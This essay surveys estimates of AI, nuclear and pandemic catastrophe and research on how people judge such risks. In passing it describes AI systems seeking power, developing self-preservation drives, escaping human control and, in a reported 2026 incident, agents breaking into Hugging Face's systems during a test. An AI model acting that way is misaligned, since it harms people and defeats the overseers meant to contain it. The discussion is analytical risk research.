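There has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, so forecasters have to break the danger into steps and judge each one. In a well-known example, whose numbers Hadshar lists, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation. Given that, he put the chance of strong incentives to use them at 80%. He gave a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended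 ways would be much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive anyway, and a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%.

This method lets critics say which step they reject, but small disagreements about each step compound into a large difference in the final estimate. Someone who thinks each of Carlsmith's numbers is a quarter too high would get about 4%, while someone who thinks there are other routes to disaster would get more than 14%. The estimates of the very worst outcomes that Hadshar collects range from 0.0005% to 10%, a 20,000-fold difference. Part of that gap comes from definitions. The 10% estimate, from the philosopher Toby Ord, covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, even if people survive.

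The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about its likelihood only for the years when it was possible. This limits a common objection to all such estimates, that nothing of the kind has ever happened. For nuclear war the record is real evidence, since armed states have had 81 years in which to start one. But no AI system in 1990 could have escaped human control and killed a tenth of humanity, so the lack of such a disaster that year is not evidence about later systems.

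A lack of precedent cannot show that the risk of human extinction is negligible, because nobody can ever look back on a past human extinction, whatever the cause. If it could, the risk of extinction by nuclear war would be negligible too. The long survival of the species does limit the estimated risk from natural causes. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so by the rule of three the risk of natural extinction is at most about 0.001% a year, or less than 0.1% by 2100. These limits are a little too low, because only a species that survived could calculate them. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI are too new for a long record of survival to give similar reassurance about them.

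The high AI estimates are also untested because the event has no precedent. Some teams in the tournament argued for low numbers partly because people have a poor record of predicting advanced AI. Others answered that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected. Both points can be true, and together they are better grounds for wide uncertainty than for any particular figure.

Individual AI researchers disagree even more than the tournament's medians suggest. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and puts it at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI to find out why experts disagree so widely.

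Their answers fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as more like an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. A researcher's answer about catastrophe therefore depends heavily on what kind of thing they think an advanced AI system would be, which nobody can yet settle by examining one.

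Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. Field takes this to mean that explaining the concepts would help. But people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. Only about one in ten people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

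The two camps overlapped. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

### Why AI and nuclear war change places

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. The same superforecasters judged both dangers, so differences between groups of people can't explain the reversal.

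Forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in human extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe puts that chance at roughly 18% for AI and a little under 2% for nuclear war. They pointed out that a nuclear war would fall mostly on the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would have a reason to bomb Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. Some also gave low estimates for AI because an AI system would gain little from the effort of hunting down remote communities. Others argued that AI systems might use up the resources people need or make the planet uninhabitable, in which case living far away would not protect those communities.

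Among the experts, AI ranked first on both outcomes. This comparison is less sound, because AI specialists estimated the AI risk and nuclear specialists estimated the nuclear risk. People may choose to study a danger because it alarms them, so the ranking could reflect how worried each group of specialists is as much as how dangerous its subject is.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best gave lower estimates. The median for extinction by AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, compared with 3% among all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting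 other forecasters are also good at predicting the future, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar doubts that anyone has shown this over such long periods, and notes that superforecasters would find it easy to predict one another because they form a small social circle.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which suggests that general pessimism accounts for some of the differences. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite cash rewards for persuading others.

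The forecasters also answered in percentages, which may have greatly affected their estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 10,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. People rarely use percentages for anything smaller than 1%, while odds remind them of lotteries. An institute employee expected a weaker effect on experts, who mostly had a view beforehand, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But even a weaker effect could be much larger than the differences in the table.

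Early results haven't shown whether to believe superforecasters or experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. These were three-year forecasts, and the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about the short run, so the results do little to show which of them is right.

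The superforecasters, at least, would probably give higher AI figures if the tournament took place now. In a follow-up survey, their median for extinction by AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts that such AI will arrive by then therefore explain part of the superforecasters' low numbers, but most of them would still have called extinction unlikely if it did.

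### Two official assessments

Bodies that advise governments have been more reluctant to give numbers. In an assessment of six global threats for the US government, RAND (2024) estimated likelihoods only "where feasible". It concluded that overall catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, though it expected no such rise from asteroids or supervolcanoes. The chapter on AI is largely about how AI could amplify other dangers, for instance by giving useful information to people who want to cause harm. On that view, a separate probability for AI would count part of the pandemic risk twice.

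The *Lancet* commission's 35 members instead estimated how many years of healthy life people could lose to each of 17 threats by 2100. They put the figure for malicious AI at about 10.4 billion years, roughly the same as for natural pandemics or for obesity, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. The obesity estimate draws on decades of medical data, but the commissioners had no global-scale AI event to work from, and the forecasters they consulted disagreed widely.

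The commission judged that only malicious AI and nuclear conflict carried a risk of extinction, though an accompanying editorial called the likelihood of both low. It also listed natural pandemics, but not as an extinction risk. Engineered pandemics could still lead to extinction, but the commission covered weapons made with the help of AI under malicious AI, as UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100* explains. It put AI systems that escape human control under the same heading, although that scenario doesn't require malice. The list isn't a ranking, because the commission included only threats with workable remedies.

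### When the rarer danger is the larger one

Obesity and AI can cost a similar number of healthy years in a calculation even though one harms people every day and the other may never do so. The same is true of deaths. Imagine one danger with a 1% chance each year of killing 20 million people and another with a 0.1% chance of killing 2 billion. Multiplying gives 200,000 expected deaths a year for the first and 2 million for the second. Over fifty years the first has about a 40% chance of happening and the second about 5%, so most people would live through the period without ever seeing the danger that was ten times worse on average. As in the earlier comparison of one-off events, fearing it more need not be an error. (Whether dread of this kind is irrational for other reasons is a separate dispute.)

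The objection to this sum is that the 0.1% is a guess. A record might support the 1%, but the yearly chance of an unprecedented event could easily be 1% or 0.001%, which would put expected deaths anywhere from 20 million a year to 20,000. With a large enough death toll, even a wildly guessed danger can outweigh a well-measured one. That is a good reason to distrust the exact total, but not to leave the rare danger out, which would amount to guessing that its probability is zero. A more modest use of the sum is to work out how wrong the guess would have to be to change which danger is larger. In this example, the rare danger stays larger unless its true yearly chance is below 0.01%, a tenth of the guess.

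The tournament's forecasts don't establish whether AI or nuclear war has the higher expected death toll, because that depends on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. Suppose every such catastrophe killed 800 million people, the minimum to count as one, and extinction killed 8 billion. On the superforecasters' medians, AI would then cause about 44 million expected deaths by 2100 and nuclear war about 37 million, even though nuclear catastrophe was more likely. If the typical catastrophe killed 2 billion instead, nuclear war would cause about 84 million expected deaths and AI about 65 million. Nuclear war has the higher expected toll once a typical catastrophe kills more than about 1.1 billion people, and no forecaster can say whether it would.

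### The experts' order beside the public's

| Group | Outcome | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public, five surveys, 2023–2025 | Mostly extinction | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | Nuclear war | AI | Pandemics |
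| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics |

The public and the superforecasters both rank nuclear war first as a cause of catastrophe. Many respondents may be thinking of catastrophe even when a pollster asks about extinction. In a survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament, 478 college graduates gave a median of 10% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, close to the nuclear experts' 8%. For extinction they gave 2%, nearly four times the experts' figure and 27 times the superforecasters'. The graduates therefore rated extinction five times less likely than catastrophe, while the experts rated it about fifteen times less likely. Answering in percentages probably explains some of this.

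The public and the forecasters disagree most about where AI ranks among possible causes of extinction. The public puts it last, while both groups of forecasters put it first. If the forecasters are right, people rank AI too low, which is hard to reconcile with the view that films have made them fear it too much. But the public also gives extinction by AI a much higher probability than the forecasters do. The median American estimate is around 15%, which is five times the AI experts' estimate and about 40 times the superforecasters'. Whether the public seems to fear AI too little or too much therefore depends on whether one compares rankings or probabilities.

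Forecasters disagree too widely to settle how much fear AI deserves. The public's 15% is absurdly high if 0.38% is right, but Yampolskiy would consider it far too low. The estimates also can't settle whether pandemics or nuclear war should rank second for extinction. The experts' figures, 1% for pandemics and 0.55% for nuclear war, come from two groups of about a dozen people each, and the superforecasters rank the two dangers in the opposite order. The benchmark for natural pandemics is much firmer, firm enough to say that people who expect one to end humanity this century are overestimating the danger.

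## How memory, news and imagination change the judged likelihood of a danger

People who have not worked out the chance of a catastrophe before a pollster asks must use some quicker method to answer. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed one such method, the availability heuristic, in which a person judges how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It has since become a standard explanation for exaggerated fears.

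### How the shortcut works

Someone who wants to know how common divorce is in her town might think of divorced couples she knows and judge by how easily they come to mind. This usually gives a decent estimate, because people encounter common things more often and so remember more examples of them.

Before people search their memory for examples, they can apparently sense how easy the search will be. In one of their ten studies, Tversky and Kahneman gave students seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers students actually named (1 would be a perfect correlation).

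People who judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind go wrong when the examples are easy to recall for some other reason. Tversky and Kahneman showed this by playing people recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Listeners who tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners were asked whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

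A better-known study in the same paper is weaker evidence. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Most people favoured the first position, although all five are more common in the third. Ease of recall could explain this, since words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K third, such as "acknowledge". But the five were drawn from the only eight English consonants that are more common in third place. Someone who knew that most consonants are more common in first place, and applied that rule to all five, would have got every answer wrong without recalling any words.

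"How easily examples come to mind" can also mean either how many examples a person finds or how easy the search feels. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991) by asking students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, even though they had found more examples, apparently because the last few had been hard to find.

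Tversky and Kahneman thought many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they had watched a film about one. They were appealing to everyday experience, and none of the ten studies tested the claim.

### Forty-one causes of death

Most of the evidence that people misjudge real dangers in this way comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The study covered 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox, which had killed nobody there since 1949, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year.

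In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared the causes of death in pairs. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but only 42% chose asthma.

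Another 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The table shows some of that group's average estimates. (They are geometric means, which stop a few enormous guesses from dominating.)

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
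| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Students' estimates of yearly deaths covered a much narrower range than the real numbers. They generally overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. If the same pattern applies to catastrophes, people will overestimate the likelihood of any very unlikely one, whether or not they can picture it.

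Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that students gave higher estimates for some causes of death than for others that were about equally common. They drew a curve through all the estimates. Tornadoes, floods, homicide, road accidents and cancer lay above it, while diabetes, stroke, asthma and tuberculosis lay below. The researchers called the first group sensational and most of the second "undramatic, quiet killers", and suggested that dramatic deaths are easier to remember.

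The students' estimate of homicide deaths was less than half the true number, although people who retell this study often say that the public overestimates homicide. The students overestimated it only relative to other common causes, such as diabetes, which they underestimated far more. The pattern also has exceptions. Lightning is at least as dramatic as a flood, but the estimate for it was only about a third of what the curve predicted, while the estimate for deaths from pregnancy, childbirth and abortion was three times the predicted number.

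Lichtenstein and colleagues warned a new group of students that publicity and ease of imagining lead to errors, and asked them not to be influenced by either. These students did no better than those who had received no warning. In a follow-up, students saw other people's wrong answers and tried to improve on them. Those who also read an explanation of the errors gave a better answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who didn't.

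The order in which people rank dangers is more reliable than their numerical estimates. A second group in the study, told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates than the road-accident group for 34 of the 41 causes, but the two groups' estimates were almost perfectly correlated. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) used four mathematically equivalent questions to ask people how deadly various conditions were. The rankings were similar each time, and fairly close to those in public health statistics, but the numbers varied enormously. These results are a reason to trust the public's ranking of nuclear war above AI more than its 15% estimate for extinction by AI.

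### What newspapers report

Dramatic deaths may be easier to remember partly because newspapers report so many of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in the daily paper of Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days in 1975. The paper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide killed more Americans than homicide. It reported 111 deaths from all diseases combined, and none from 19 of the 41 causes studied, including diabetes and breast cancer.

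In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic added a Massachusetts newspaper. Though on opposite coasts, the two papers emphasized much the same causes of death. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet homicide got about three times as many articles. Combs and Slovic concluded that newspapers greatly underreported disease and overreported violent and catastrophic deaths.

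The number of deaths the Eugene newspaper reported from each cause also predicted which causes students would rate too high for their true frequency, and did so better than any other single measure Lichtenstein and colleagues tried. But this does not show that the newspaper caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already consider important, as Combs and Slovic pointed out. The students may also have drawn on deaths among people they knew, which at their age are more often from road accidents than from strokes.

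### Deaths among people one knows

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, followed up this last possibility. They noted that researchers had usually used the availability heuristic to explain results after the fact, without testing its predictions. So they set out four ways a person might decide which of two risks is more common, and compared each with the choices people in Germany made.

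One possibility is that people think of family, friends and acquaintances who have died of each cause, and choose the cause with more cases. Another is that they choose the cause whose name feels more familiar. The researchers estimated this familiarity from how often the German press mentioned each cause. A third possibility is that people keep a rough tally of events without trying to, rather than searching for examples, and their uncertainty pulls every estimate towards the middle. The last is that they judge a cause by its category, such as natural hazards or diseases.

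Counting cases among acquaintances and keeping a rough tally both matched people's choices well, to about the same degree, while familiarity from the press did worse. The rough tally explains the narrow range of the 1978 estimates without reference to how dramatic each cause of death is. Someone who is unsure about botulism can't guess far below the true figure of two deaths a year, but can easily guess hundreds. For heart disease there is far more room to guess too low. People may therefore overestimate rare causes because they are uncertain, rather than because rare deaths are vivid.

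A later paper, *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012), compared availability with the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by the feeling it gives them. Students estimated how many deaths various causes produced, and judged how risky each cause seemed and how much society should spend to prevent one death from it. Cases among people they knew predicted their answers best, while cases from the media hardly mattered. Feelings mattered more for judgements of riskiness and spending than for estimates of deaths. The paper also reports evidence that some people used both heuristics, either one after the other or mixed together.

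Hakes describes earlier work by economists in which people's beliefs about causes of death also depended strongly on how many years of life each cause takes and how much it threatens their own age group. A 20-year-old might wrongly believe that road accidents kill more people in her country than strokes do, because road accidents are generally the greater danger to people her age.

### How much of the media's distortion survives

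Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, was the first to statistically test the 1978 conclusion, which had long been in the textbooks. He classed 22 of the 41 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on what the original researchers had written about them. He then compared three studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates: the original one and the German and Swiss studies he had worked on.

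For each study he ranked the causes by true frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates, then compared the rankings. On a scale from 0 for the rarest cause to 1 for the most common, media coverage moved dramatic causes up relative to undramatic ones by about 0.26, or a quarter of the list. People's estimates moved them up by only 0.03. So about an eighth of the distortion in the media showed up in what people believed, though given the statistical uncertainty the share could be anywhere from zero to somewhat more than a third.

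Only the American data from 1978 showed the pattern in people's estimates, and the German and Swiss data counted against it. Across the three studies, the number of cases people recalled from their own social circles predicted their estimates, but media coverage did not.

The phrase "unbiased minds" in Pachur's title slightly overstates his findings. When he added eight more sets of estimates that had no media measure, the combined result still leaned against an effect of drama but was inconclusive. When he replaced his two categories with 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause was, the combined data did show a small effect, though the statistical evidence for including it remained inconclusive. Ranks are also a crude measure, because people can greatly exaggerate a danger without changing its rank. Even so, the claim that news coverage distorts the public's idea of what kills people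 rests mainly on one small study of students in Oregon.

This reassuring result can't be applied directly to nuclear war or AI. Lichtenstein and colleagues left out causes of death whose numbers swing widely from year to year, so their list has no wars or pandemics, and it has no AI either. More importantly, people seem to resist the media's distortion because they can draw on better evidence, such as what has happened to people they know. Since COVID-19, many people can do this for pandemics, but nobody can do it for AI catastrophe, and very few people alive knew anyone who died at Hiroshima or Nagasaki. People may have only news, fiction and argument to go on when they judge those two dangers, and the cause-of-death studies can't show how much these sources distort their judgments.

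### Picturing what has never happened

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely an unprecedented event is by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems likely if a convincing story comes easily, and impossible if none comes. They offered this as a proposal for further research, and others soon tested it.

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning, and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result they had imagined was more likely than the other group did. They had learned nothing new about either candidate, so imagining the result must have changed their judgement.

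Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) that imagining a danger can also make it seem less likely. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given vague or hidden ones, such as an inflamed liver. Some only read the description, while others also had to imagine having the disease. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, but those who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about them.

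This reversal fits Schwarz's finding that a hard search lowers the estimate. It also casts some doubt on the idea that thinking about AI makes people more afraid of it. Most people can describe a nuclear war step by step, from a crisis to a launch to a city on fire. It is much harder to say how a computer program would kill everyone. Someone who tries and gets stuck might conclude that it can't happen, even though there may be a way she didn't think of. If so, asking people to picture an AI catastrophe would lower their estimates unless someone also supplied the steps.

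*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, a 1991 review by Derek Koehler, offers another explanation for the imagination experiments. Koehler argued that people who imagine an outcome treat it as true for a while and see the evidence in that light. On this account, which outcome people consider matters more than how easily they imagine it, so they can correct the error by also imagining the opposite outcome, such as a crisis in which both sides back down.

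Experience can also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains saw no need to worry about losses greater than those from recent floods. COVID-19 may have had a similar effect on Britons' answers about pandemics and extinction. The availability heuristic can accommodate this only because it is so flexible that the same vivid memory can count as an example of the danger or as evidence of its limits.

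### Why detail makes a story more convincing

A story about a catastrophe is easier to follow when it describes how the catastrophe begins. But every added detail makes the story less probable, because all of its parts have to come true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people often miss this. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, which came up earlier with YouGov's question about nuclear extinction.

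In one experiment, some students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it's one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the average estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

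Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them about the following year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group gave a 0.47% chance, more than three times as high, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break. Forecasters asked only about the break had to think of a reason themselves, and evidently many didn't find a good one.

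Critics argue that the fallacy depends largely on how the question is worded. People may take "probable" to mean "plausible", and a story that includes a cause is more plausible. Tversky and Kahneman's own paper partly supports the critics. In a question about heart attacks, about two-thirds of people made the mistake when they answered in percentages, but only about a quarter did when they estimated how many of 100 men would fit each description. Picturing 100 men makes it easier to see that those who fit both descriptions are included among those who fit either one.

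Nobody can easily picture 100 futures in the same way, so the weaker version of the effect may not apply to nuclear war or AI. The two flood estimates may differ because the students given the earthquake scenario exaggerated the risk, or because the others forgot about earthquakes and underestimated it. A detailed scenario can raise people's estimate for one route to disaster, and it can also remind them of a real route they had overlooked. The experiments show that people's answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

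### Whether vividness itself has an effect

None of this shows that vivid presentation changes judgements when the facts stay the same. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments that compared concrete with dull wording, messages with and without pictures, and film with text. Most found no difference in how persuaded people were. The main exception was stories about individual people, which often had more influence than statistics.

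The idea may have survived this because vividness *seems* to work. Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues tested this in *The Vividness Effect: Elusive or Illusory?* (1988). Colourful language did not change participants' own opinions, but they thought it would persuade other people. A critic who says the public has fallen for frightening images of AI could also be assuming that vividness persuades others.

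Later reviews have found more support for an effect of vividness. Blondé and Girandola found a modest average effect on attitudes. Traci Freling and colleagues compared stories with statistics in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others). Statistics had more influence when people had little emotional stake in a subject, while stories had more influence when it involved a severe threat or people's own health. Catastrophes are severe threats, so if the result carries over, vivid cases should affect views of them more than views of the products and policies in many persuasion studies.

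Most of these experiments measured attitudes or intentions, and people can change their attitude to a danger without changing their estimate of its probability. Cornelia Betsch and colleagues came closer to testing judged probability in *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks* (2011). Their participants saw the rate of side effects from an invented vaccine and then read personal accounts by people who had taken it. The more accounts mentioned side effects, the riskier the vaccine seemed, even though participants had the statistics. Emotional accounts had a stronger effect than plain ones. This is good evidence that vivid cases can change perceived risk when the stated numbers stay the same. However, participants may have treated each account as further evidence, and the finding may not apply to human extinction, since there are no personal accounts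 of it.

### Worry after real events

Worrying more after a disaster in the news can be reasonable. The event may have increased the danger or shown that it was already greater than people realised. People are misled by the event's visibility only if they raise their estimates when it has done neither.

COVID-19 increased the danger people were asked about. In March 2020, 79% of Americans called the spread of infectious disease a major threat to their country, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat*. That was 27 points higher than in 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Those who saw a major threat were right, since the new virus was spreading through the United States and killed about a million people there over the following two years.

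The 52% in 2014 is more likely to reflect visibility, since Ebola killed two people in the United States. But Pew had asked about infectious disease in general, and influenza kills thousands of Americans in an ordinary year. Without the figure for a year with no epidemic in the news, we cannot tell how much Ebola raised the percentage.

Concern fell again after the pandemic. In early 2021, about seven in ten Americans told Pew that limiting the spread of infectious disease should be a top foreign policy priority. By spring 2024, about half did. COVID-19 had become much less deadly by then, so some of the fall was reasonable. But the chance that a new pandemic will start hardly depends on how the last one is going, and a government that wants to prevent the next one has to act between pandemics. People may have been judging future pandemics by the news, or they may simply have been answering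 a question about the present.

Concern about nuclear war followed a similar course in Britain. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many more people named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, but about a third of that rise had disappeared by 2023. Most experts agreed that the danger had grown. In October 2022 President Biden compared it to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in January 2023 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger, closer to midnight than it had ever been. So the rise in public concern looks like a response to a real change. The later fall is harder to interpret, because the war was still going on. People may have got used to it, or they may have noticed that Russia had threatened to use nuclear weapons for a year without doing so, which is a fair reason to lower an estimate a little.

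The AI events of 2026 mostly revealed a danger that already existed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in a report the following month. The agents were no more dangerous after the public heard about the break-in than before, but people had learned that such systems could do this outside a laboratory exercise and that their developer had failed to contain them. A person who became more worried on hearing this was using relevant evidence, even if the headlines brought it to her attention.

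It isn't clear that the break-in made many people more worried. Quinnipiac asked about harm in daily life before and after it, and the answers show no sign of an increase, though that question isn't about catastrophe and could have missed a change. YouGov asked about extinction and found more worry than in 2023 among liberals, but not among conservatives. Three years of other news could also explain that rise. If visible incidents raised worry by themselves, they should have raised it in both groups, unless conservatives had heard much less about them. People seem to interpret such news according to what they already think about technology companies and the government.

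### Is there a limited amount of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber described people as having a "finite pool of worry" in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She pointed to farmers in Argentina who had become less worried about politics as they grew more worried about the climate. If worry is limited in this way, a war that makes nuclear weapons more frightening should make pandemics and AI less so.

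COVID-19 was an unusually good test of the idea that people can only worry about so much at once, because it became a huge new worry everywhere within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed Britons about climate change in April 2019 and questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020. If worry were limited, concern about the climate should have fallen, but *Effect of the "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021) reports that it did not.

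Studies of what people talk about have had different results. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh examined Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021 and found that people posted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. They took this as support for Weber's idea, but people can post less about a problem and still be just as worried about it.

Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues tried to separate worry from attention in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). Attention seemed to be limited, because as people's attention to COVID-19 rose, their attention to the climate fell. Worry didn't follow this pattern, and people who were more worried about the virus tended to be more worried about climate change too. Some of that is probably temperament, since anxious people worry about many things. Comparing different people also can't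 rule out that one worry displaces another within the same person. The British survey followed individuals, so it is better evidence on that point.

The answers about extinction fit the idea that people have limited attention better than the idea that they have limited worry. When more Britons named nuclear war in 2022, they named the other causes almost as often as before, even though respondents could pick only three. But a war or a rise in prices could push AI out of someone's top two priorities without changing how much she worries about it.

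## What makes people dread a hazard

In the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year. The availability heuristic can't explain this, because they didn't think deaths from nuclear power were common. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) reported that they expected a disastrous year to be about 100 times as deadly as an average one. That came to only about 2,000 deaths, far fewer than they thought cars caused in an ordinary year, so something besides the number of deaths made nuclear power seem risky.

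### Rating hazards on many qualities

Psychologists have studied what makes people dread a hazard with a method called the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate hazards on many qualities and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) recruited 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses. The 30 hazards ranged from handguns and nuclear power to swimming and food colouring. Some participants ranked the hazards by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a hazard five times as risky got 50. Everyone also rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities.

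The researchers averaged the ratings, which left nine numbers for each hazard. Many of these numbers rose and fell together. For instance, people tended to rate the hazards they considered voluntary as controllable and familiar too. Factor analysis finds such groups of ratings and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor, much as a teacher might combine a pupil's marks in algebra and geometry into one mark for maths. Each quality has a loading on each factor, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely the two go together.

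The table gives the loadings from the 1978 study and from a 2013 repeat, which Fox-Glassman and Weber reported in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). The two factors are now usually called "unknown risk" and "dread risk".

| What a rating of 7 meant | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People face the risk involuntarily | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
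| Death comes later, not at once | 0.70 | -0.45 | 0.83 | -0.18 |
| Those exposed don't know the risk | 0.88 | -0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 0.88 | -0.28 | 0.85 | -0.10 |
| Skill or care can prevent harm | -0.83 | -0.24 | -0.34 | -0.88 |
| The risk is old | -0.87 | 0.14 | -0.88 | -0.31 |
| It kills many people at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | -0.18 | 0.85 |
| People feel great dread of it | 0.67 | 0.60 | -0.20 | 0.90 |
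| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | -0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978 the first factor accounted for 59% of the variation in the ratings and the second for 21%, so two scores per hazard captured about four-fifths of the variation in the original nine.

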